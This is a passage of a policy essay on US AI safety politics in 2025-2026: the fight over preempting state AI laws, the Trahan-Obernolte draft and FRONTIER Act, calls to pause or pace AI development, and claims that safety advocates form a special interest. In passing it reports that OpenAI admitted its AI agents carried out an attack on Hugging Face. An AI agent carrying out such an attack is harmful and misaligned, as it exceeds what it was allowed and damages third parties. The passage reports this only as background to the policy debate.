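In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. ARI joined Public Citizen and another advocacy group, Accountable Tech, in a petition that gathered 25,000 signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. In Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the moratorium could tear down transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. On 1 July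 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Opposing the moratorium was easy for AI safety groups because it offered them nothing on safety. They could work with unions, children's charities, musicians and populist Republicans without first agreeing on what federal AI law should contain.

The administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic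 Privacy Information Center, argued throughout that a president can't cancel state laws by order. If he is right, preemption required an act of Congress and some Democratic votes.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had called the moratorium "morally bankrupt" but wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to act. On 21 May, after news of their talks got out, a coalition of advocacy groups urged her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws" in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). By opposing any such deal, the groups ruled out a trade before they had seen what she was getting in return.

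### What the Trahan-Obernolte draft offered on safety

Trahan and Obernolte published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, to get comments before introducing it. Two other Democrats and two Republicans supported the release (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Most of the draft's 269 pages dealt with other things, such as teacher training and labour statistics.

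The safety rules applied to companies that had trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable kind, and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, says this would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company would have had to do the following:

- publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and a document on each new model's abilities and test results
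- report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the government
- let a licensed outside auditor check regularly whether its precautions were adequate.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would have licensed the auditors and written the detailed rules. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

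Bullock's case for the draft depends mainly on those detailed rules. California already makes companies publish safety plans, but xAI complies with a short, general document, and the state can't easily demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard. A 2026 Illinois law requires audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the law specifies little about what an audit must include. Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those that approved everything.

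He also found two serious gaps. The draft protected employees who reported a crime but not those who reported dangerous but legal activity, and in AI development the second kind of report may well be more important. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. The government could fine a company for refusing an audit, but perhaps not for ignoring the result.

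### What the draft would have blocked

In exchange, the draft would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development covered everything a company did to a model before releasing it, including choosing its training goals, training it and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still have regulated how people used AI after release and enforced general laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination.

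Supporters and opponents read this very differently. Trahan said the draft took the toughest state laws and made them national. Bullock thought most AI safety groups would probably have accepted the draft or stayed neutral if it had replaced only the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but he doubted that a court would read it so narrowly.

A state law against chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves applies to a product already on the market, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, the company could argue in court that the law really regulates development. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, where it treated California's ban on selling certain pork as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could give. Bullock was unsure whether child-safety laws for chatbots would survive.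 He was nearly certain that the draft would have blocked a California law that makes developers describe their training data and part of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

Trahan's office agreed about the California law, telling Saxena (2026) for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would also have overridden parts of a state law on labelling AI-generated content. So even on its sponsors' reading, the draft went beyond catastrophic risk.

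Bullock worried most that the draft would block laws states had not yet written. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and the existing state laws were meant as a first step. A freeze until 2029 could have left the country with rules designed for the models of 2026, so he judged the draft harmful on balance as written, though he considered it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed.

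### ARI's advertisements

ARI began its campaign before the draft came out. In May it started a petition with Encode, Public Citizen and other groups to ask Trahan not to sponsor preemption. On the Monday before the release, it announced two advertisements in her district, in which it told viewers to call her office.

MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes both ads and puts the cost in six figures. One shows film of civil rights marches in the 1960s, then claims that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan is taking their side. The other plays a mournful "Amazing Grace" over headlines about a boy's suicide and a school shooting in which chatbots may have played a part. Neither ad mentions audits or incident reporting.

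The civil rights advertisement was misleading, because the draft left the general discrimination laws alone and an employer who used AI to discriminate would still have broken them. The other advertisement had more basis, because child-safety laws for chatbots were among the state rules that a court might not have upheld. But it implied something much worse than a legal dispute over which rules would stand.

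Carson explained ARI's reasons for the campaign in its announcement (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). He wanted to mobilise a broad coalition in support of guardrails, and said Trahan had "many paths" to federal safeguards that did not sweep away state protections for children, civil rights and privacy. On the day the draft was released, he said it turned a floor into a "federal ceiling" (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). He was more measured in a Boston Globe article, accepting that the draft preserved general laws and many rules on released products, and that Trahan was right to want federal standards.

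These reasons are consistent with what ARI had said in 2025, but they don't explain why it attacked a member who agreed with it on most things and faced only token opposition for re-election. MASSterList's columnist thought the attack would probably alienate an ally or warn others against working with Republicans.

Like ARI, more than 200 state legislators and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Massachusetts were also turning against Trahan. The Democrats who lead the party's House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Some industry groups objected too, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), though two large software and technology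 associations supported it.

### Leicht's argument about coalitions

Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks AI safety groups made compromise hard for themselves a year earlier, when they joined an alliance to defeat the moratorium. Its members ranged from establishment Democrats to Breitbart readers. The alliance was very good at blocking things because they needed to agree only on what they opposed, but it could not easily bargain. Unions and children's charities gain little from audits of frontier models, so they had no reason to accept preemption in exchange. If ARI had taken the deal, it would have abandoned partners it expected to need again.

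Fundraising then made the commitment harder to drop. When Anthropic looked for a political group to support, Leicht writes, only a few established 501(c)(4)s had credible leaders. AI company staff who want to donate have the same few options. These groups grow and build connections and a track record, which attracts more donors, but they keep their earlier commitments. A donor who would gladly accept preemption in exchange for strong federal audits may find no experienced group that agrees.

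On this account, donors don't tell ARI what to think, and the dates support that. ARI was fighting preemption by spring 2025, months before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action, the other group Carson leads. The money went to people who already held the position, which suggests selection rather than influence. A donor who cared only about catastrophic risk would also have been unlikely to pay for ARI's stance, since that donor would have liked the draft's safety rules more than most of ARI's partners did. ARI's alliances explain its consistency better than its funding does. The Open Philanthropy grants came earlier, so their influence is harder to rule out, but no public evidence connects them to this position.

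Leicht's more speculative claim is that politicians who care about AI safety but disagree with its advocates on other matters will see what happened to Trahan and keep their ideas to themselves. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The four members who stood beside Trahan and Obernolte in June all sponsored the revised bill in July, after seeing the advertisements.

### The case for waiting

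Leicht gives a fair account of the opposing view, that advocates should wait. On this view, voters were paying more attention to AI every month and states kept passing laws, so each deal should be better than the last. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to regulate technology, and no Democrat could build a majority against unions and child-safety groups. An early deal would have given up the state laws, the advocates' best bargaining chip, before they were most valuable.

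Suppose a group can support a bill now, worth $V_1$ to it, with a chance $p_1$ of becoming law, or hold out for a better one worth $V_2$ with a chance $p_2$. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, it should wait if

$$p_2 V_2 > p_1 V_1.$$

If the later bill is twice as good, waiting is better as long as that bill's chance of passing is more than half the first bill's. The two sides mostly disagree about the first bill's value, $V_1$. Bullock thought it was negative, so the draft wasn't worth passing whatever its chances, although he wanted critics to help fix it. Leicht thinks it was positive but accepts that the draft's chance of passing, $p_1$, was close to zero anyway, so opposing it lost little. His complaint is about how the groups opposed it and what that did to later bargains.

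The weakness in the case for waiting is the harm done before Congress acts. Until then, the executive branch deals with each dangerous model as it appears, much as it did with Fable 5.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The text did improve after seven weeks of comments. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It explicitly protected state laws on children, general laws, and rules for companies that use AI. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

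| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Any that specifically regulate AI development | New duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports | Only laws less strict than the federal rules |
| Notable safety provision | Licensed auditors | Emergency orders to halt a model | Audits of AI systems that help build new ones |
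| Obernolte's position | Co-author | Co-author | Had not signed on |

Several opponents changed their minds about the bill. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called it "meaningfully better" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, two months after Encode had backed the petition against Trahan. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, had also opposed the June draft and now endorsed the bill. The groups still objected to broad preemption, but the sponsors had met most of that objection.

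Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) moved less. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), it agreed that the bill was an improvement and welcomed the government's power to halt a model, but objected that the company would still decide first whether a high-risk model was acceptable to release. This objection comes close to the old argument for licensing, because a licence would make the company wait for approval, whereas an emergency-order power lets it release a model unless the government stops it.

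The advertisements may have helped produce the better bill, but it is hard to say how much. Public Knowledge got the change it wanted by opposing the draft while offering to work on it, and Bullock had asked for nearly the same change in an article. The attack on Hugging Face can't have influenced the rewriting much, because OpenAI admitted responsibility only two days before the bill appeared. It did help the sponsors argue for the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the incident when she explained her support (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

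In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The election changed both sides' incentives. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. If the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within three days but could not allow 30. The outline addresses Carson's complaint about a ceiling almost word for word. It also removes most of what the industry and Obernolte wanted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

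Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress sits on 3 January. By the end of November, Trahan had not released her full text and the House had passed neither version. Those who argued for waiting now have a better bill on paper, but it may have lost its main Republican supporter.

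### Slowing or pausing development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no major company paused. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei both signed this statement, which was much easier to sign because it called for no particular policy.

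For the next two years most Washington groups avoided the subject, including the Center for AI Policy after congressional aides lost interest. Political feasibility explains this well. In 2024 MIRI turned to campaigning for a halt in response to the evidence as it saw it, and almost every donor was harder to persuade of the new position.

The Future of Life Institute also kept its position. In October 2025 it organised another statement, this time for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The institute's endowment let it be patient, but PauseAI held the same position with very little money, so funding can't be the whole explanation. PauseAI's volunteers work for it because they want a pause, and they would probably leave if the group asked for something else.

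In 2026 milder language became common. "Pacing" lets work on more capable systems continue at a speed that leaves room for testing, whereas a pause stops that work for a time. In September Amodei called for pacing in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on how fast to go, and international cooperation. This was a considerable change, since he had not signed the 2023 letter. Another appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for slower development. The most likely reasons for the shift are the summer's security incidents and how quickly AI was taking over AI research, although a leading company may also benefit commercially from a slower race.

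Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, with a bill that would pause advanced AI development and create a federal agency to ban superintelligence. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) reviews the main proposals in Congress and calls this the only one substantially more ambitious than the rest. Such a bill would have been hard to imagine in 2023, and the groups that had kept asking for a halt deserve some credit for having the idea ready. But most of the new interest came after two events that no donor arranged, the hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

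### What safety groups want from the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI bill would need at least four Republicans. President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so even with every Democrat in favor, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

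Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks some measures could meet that threshold. He lists better protection against model theft, export controls on chips, whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and the ability to shut a model down. Money for CAISI could go into a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. He also wants company staff to answer questions under oath, which Congress can require without the president's agreement.

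Most safety groups would support much of that list but disagree about whether to settle for it. Wiblin thinks these steps fall far short, and that a real slowdown will need another shock at least as alarming as the events of 2026. He wants some people to draft strong legislation now for that moment, and California to act in the meantime. He expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan because it is easy to explain. Others would take the bipartisan bill within reach. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (August 2026), for instance, the Alliance for Secure AI urged Congress to agree on a federal framework. Those who want a bigger law also disagree about its content. MIRI has drafted an international treaty, ControlAI has its own text, and the Center for AI Policy's old bill is still in circulation.

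State laws remain the hardest point. Floor preemption should suit ARI, but someone has to decide which of two laws is stricter when, for example, a state demands faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal rules do. Companies would surely take such cases to court. The coalition that told Trahan to reject any deal would also have to decide whether this one counts, because it still overrides weaker state laws. Trahan may come under pressure to give up the floor again to win Republican votes in the Senate.

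A newer dispute is over who may audit AI companies. According to ethanelasky, people involved in drafting one bill have discussed allowing only for-profit auditors, barring recent employees of AI companies, or excluding auditors whose funders have ties to those companies. The last condition could exclude anyone funded by Coefficient Giving, because Dustin Moskovitz, who funds it, invested early in Anthropic. This is one person's report of private conversations, and the final text may contain none of it. Ethanelasky finds the idea ludicrous because it could exclude METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most experienced testers. But an auditor should not get its income from someone with a stake in the company it checks, and safety groups would surely object to an auditor funded by Nvidia.

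## Is catastrophic-risk policy a special interest?

The dispute over who may audit AI companies is part of a larger dispute over whether AI safety advocates have become a special interest themselves. In September 2026 President Trump wrote that the public would soon find out that people who warn about AI are working for others who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind". He didn't name those others in the post, which is quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). Citing an Axios story, Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that a memo attacking effective altruism as "globalist" and sectarian also circulated in the White House that month. From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes the movement as a moral excuse for very rich people to seek power,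 but accepts that some of its followers fund worthy projects.

None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick may want to sell you a new one, but he may still be right. His motive matters because you can't judge the lock yourself. If he says the same about every lock, you can't learn anything about yours from his opinion, so you have to test the lock or ask someone else.

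### Two tests

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a policy is worth $V$ in total to a group, one member would get a share $s$ of that, and a successful campaign for it costs $C$. The member gains by paying for the whole campaign alone if

$$sV > C.$$

If a rule let five AI companies charge Americans an extra $10 billion a year by keeping out competitors, each company would gain $2 billion and could easily justify a $10 million lobbying campaign. The rule would cost each of 250 million adults $40, which is too little for most people to organise against. On this account, a special interest is a small group whose members each have a lot at stake and who can win at the expense of many people who each have little at stake.

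In *Lobbying for the People* (1977), the political scientist Jeffrey Berry defined a public-interest group as one that seeks a collective good which won't selectively and materially benefit its own members or activists. Advocates who prevent a catastrophe do benefit, but not selectively, because everyone else survives too. A group can meet Berry's definition and still be wrong about what the public needs.

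**Donors** mostly pass Berry's test. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn would gain no more than anyone else from avoiding a catastrophe, although their investments in Anthropic complicate this. They look more like a special interest on Olson's account, because each can pay for a whole campaign and so has the political advantages of a small group, even where the rest of humanity shares their stake.

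**Nonprofit staff** earn their living from the campaign, but Berry asks who gains if it succeeds, and complete success could put some of them out of work. Particular policies, however, can create work for experts. A law that requires outside audits creates customers for auditors, and a new federal office has to hire people who understand AI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the experts it funds "could then get hired by the regulators". He meant this as a public benefit, and it may well be one, but it also benefits the experts.

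AI companies fail both tests whenever a rule hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. There are only a few AI companies, and they have billions of dollars at stake. Such a rule may still be good. A carmaker with excellent brakes would profit from a strict brake law, which would also save lives.

### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere people can end up helping a special interest. Baptists in parts of the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet for the Baptists to give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and for the bootleggers to profit from it.

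Marc Andreessen applied "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists, and executives who ask for regulation as bootleggers who want a government-protected cartel. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI, later accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pigman reported. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain. Andreessen also has a stake, since he invests in AI start-ups and helped to fund Leading the Future.

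Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wants more regulation of AI, but she argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a licensing system would entrench the existing giants because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules for the most advanced models put costs on companies with vast resources and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems.

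Whether Levine or Raji is right depends on how the law is written. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year whatever a company's size. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%, which would probably put it out of business. If the law covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, as Trahan and Obernolte's June 2026 draft did, the start-up pays nothing and a company just above the threshold pays about 4%. Levine's argument holds for a threshold like that. Raji's holds if every developer of a large model needs a licence, because a newcomer with investors but no revenue would have to satisfy officials who already know its bigger rivals.

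The companies' behaviour only partly fits the charge. Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it a month later because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI then fought SB 1047, and in 2026 the nearest thing to a federal licence took one of Anthropic's own models off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Sacks by listing the company's government contracts, its support for Trump's AI plan and its preference for a national standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). This may have helped relations with the White House, but it was a weak reply, since a national standard can also protect a large company.

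Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down gave critics a better example. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, argues that he and Altman want a cartel whose compliance costs would shut out smaller firms. An agreement between leading companies to slow down does resemble a cartel, in which firms agree to produce less. But if the agreement covered only the leaders, everyone behind them could catch up. The leaders would gain mainly if the government also held back their rivals, or if the race was costing them more than they wanted to spend. A slowdown also has to cover everyone if it is to make anyone safer. Commercial interest and concern for safety therefore lead to the same proposal, so the proposal is poor evidence of its backers' motives.

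Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that the warnings can't be a corporate invention, because people outside the companies share them. It says that over half of surveyed researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, though the published share ranges from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was asked. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Zvi Mowshowitz adds on thezvi that AI companies discourage staff from discussing extinction in public, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to scare people.

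This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It is much weaker evidence against Yandle's argument, in which the Baptists are sincere too. An independent scientist can sincerely fear AI while a company's lobbyists support, among the rules he would accept, the ones that hurt their competitors most.

### Ties between the funders and the companies

Licensing drew so much suspicion in 2023 partly because Open Philanthropy's leaders had close ties to two companies that might have benefited. Some of those ties have since ended, and others have become closer.

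| Tie | In October 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | He had joined a $124 million investment round in 2021 | He moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, by Longterm Wiki's account |
| Anthropic's board | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of four directors | He left in 2024 |
| The trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors | RAND's Jason Matheny was one of five trustees | He left in December 2023 |
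| Holden Karnofsky, husband of Anthropic's president | He directed AI strategy at Open Philanthropy | He works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its main safety policy |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy had given it $30 million, and Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana | Its foundation hired a senior member of Coefficient's staff |

Levine told Politico that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine also called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same safety reasons that guided his giving, and pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy. In 2026 Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

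Moskovitz's pledge answers the charge that he wants to get richer. But the groups he supports still have an interest in Anthropic's success, because he will have more to give away if it does well. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a similar point about the whole field. Coefficient's money has come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, but the next large donors will be people with shares in AI companies. If those shares fell sharply, the groups that examine the companies could lose much of their income.

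Karnofsky has acknowledged part of this problem, writing, as Transformer reported, that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from company staff.

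Effective altruists also have much closer social ties to Anthropic than to its rivals. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined.

If these ties controlled policy, Coefficient's grantees should support the same policies as Anthropic. They often do, but preemption of state laws is an exception. Anthropic told the White House that it preferred a national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has had large grants from Open Philanthropy, fought to keep state laws. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Amodei had also opposed the ten-year ban on state laws in 2025. So there is some evidence that ARI sets its positions independently, but no clear case of its independence harming Anthropic's interests.

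### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

Raji also worried that Congress would neglect AI's existing harms, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, and pass "fundamentally inappropriate" rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely any of it was. An anonymous biosecurity researcher told Politico, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that advocates were winning over Washington through repetition. The researcher complained that people had skipped studies of the question "Is there risk?"

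The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested whether public concern about AI catastrophe displaces concern about AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, some people read headlines about AI threatening humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their bigger concern.

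That result is less reassuring about Congress than about voters. Someone reading a headline can easily worry about two issues at once, but a committee that spends its week on licensing can't spend the same week on privacy. No published study seems to have measured displacement in Congress, for instance by comparing the hearing time each subject got before and after AI safety groups began lobbying.

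Congress's record doesn't fit the charge well. In 2025 it enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent, but by the end of November 2026 it had passed no binding safety law for the most advanced models. It had also failed to pass a general privacy law for years before most members had heard of extinction risk, so it is hard to blame AI safety groups for that failure.

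The June 2026 draft was the closest Congress came to trading one kind of protection for the other, and ARI campaigned against it. A safety group with fewer allies who cared about state laws might have supported it.

Some people who distrusted AI safety advocates have since joined them. In a September 2026 recording of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said the left had long seen advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as AI companies. She thought public anger about data centres then merged with fear of AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that concern about one AI risk can increase concern about another.

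The charge is more convincing about expertise, because donors affect which specialists are available when a senator wants advice.

### Many groups with the same few funders

In 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) summarises as an alleged $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruists. The idea of a plot distracts from the better argument that lawmakers may count one opinion several times.

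Ten groups that agree are impressive only if they reached their views separately. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same ones. In a simple statistical model, $n$ groups are worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For ten groups and a correlation of 0.5, this gives $10/5.5 \approx 1.8$. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI safety groups. Shared funding probably raises it, but so does reading the same books, and people who learned from the same books may still be right.

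Defenders reply that no one is in charge of effective altruism. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, even though it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told" (Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). This reply answers the claim that someone gives orders, but not the concern about shared funding, which can make groups agree without orders.

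The best evidence that catastrophic-risk policy is a special interest comes from two campaigns that grew out of the Center for AI Safety. Humans First now addresses Trump's supporters. Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate groups, wants AI paused and put under public control. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to help students walk out of more than 100 colleges. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety and helped organise Humans First's New York meeting in March, according to the Washington Examiner.

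A senator who heard from both campaigns could easily think the left and right had become alarmed independently. Many of the people who joined surely had their own reasons. But Irreplaceable names no donors on its website, so outsiders can't tell how much of the campaign would exist without the Center for AI Safety's backers. The Dossier puts Coefficient's past grants to the center at more than $12 million.

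### The Stanford Review's allegation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the much bolder claim that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-ordered slowdown. It alleged that they had used the attack on Hugging Face, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Jacob Coxon's resignation to build support.

The best-documented part is the letter of 28 July, in which 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies called on the government to slow automated AI development, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, provided what the organisers called "organizational support". Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Guidelight's leaders are Page Hedley, who spoke at an effective altruism conference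 in 2016 and later worked for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, and Steven Adler. People from the AI safety movement therefore helped to organise the letter, but they acknowledged this openly, and the signatories worked for companies that compete fiercely with each other.

Several other links are weaker than they look:

- Adler gave money to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that gets most of its funds from Public First. The Review uses this to connect him with Anthropic, but Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending its money on elections.
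- The Review describes FLI as Tallinn's organisation. He is one of its co-founders and sits on its board, but most of its money came from Vitalik Buterin.
- Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's admission. He and Lori Trahan had published the first version seven weeks earlier.
- Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among those of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so these rankings must count gifts from employees or a company PAC. Obernolte had also written the preemption clause that most safety groups were fighting.

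METR and Redwood Research, which published an outside investigation of the attack on 26 August, are close to the movement. Coefficient gave Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025, and one of the investigation's three authors used to work at Coefficient. But OpenAI chose the two groups and let their researchers work on its premises for six days, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had also already accepted responsibility, so the basic facts don't depend on the two groups' account. A more reasonable complaint is that OpenAI had few other groups to choose from, which ChinaTalk calls METR's "monopoly on trust".

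Coxon's resignation was certainly planned in advance. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Kokotajlo and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, were among three people who shared the post within 15 minutes. They almost certainly knew it was coming. People who resign in protest often tell a journalist and a few allies first, so this is good evidence that several people coordinated an announcement, but very weak evidence of a plan that began in July. Coxon also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which would be surprising in a campaign run on its behalf, though Amodei later said he agreed with him.

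A link between two people is evidence of a plot only if it would be less likely without one. The Review counts forum accounts, old jobs, marriages and past relationships as links. In such a small field, that method would connect almost any two people, including many who disagree. It would connect Transformer with the super PACs it criticised for hiding their donors. The Review cites no message, budget or witness showing that anyone planned the whole sequence. Sun also describes long arguments within the movement over whether to talk to Bernie Sanders or Tucker Carlson at all, which makes a master plan less likely.

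### What the $5.9 billion counts

The other widely repeated claim concerns the network's size. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts the spending of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic at $5.9 billion. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Buzzetti, rounds this up to $6 billion and describes all of it as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

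Bull Moose's summary doesn't fully break down the total, but Coefficient's grants account for $3.9 billion of it, or about two-thirds. Those grants cover every cause Coefficient supports. Coefficient now reports more than $8 billion in grants since 2014 through 14 funds, much of it for work like malaria prevention. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes the $1 billion Coefficient committed to global health charities in 2026. That is roughly half of what Coefficient expects to give this year.

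Coefficient's spending on AI safety is much smaller. The $330 million that Matsakis reported in 2023, plus the commitments for 2024 and 2025, comes to

$$\$330 \text{ million} + \$168 \text{ million} + \$351 \text{ million} \approx \$850 \text{ million},$$

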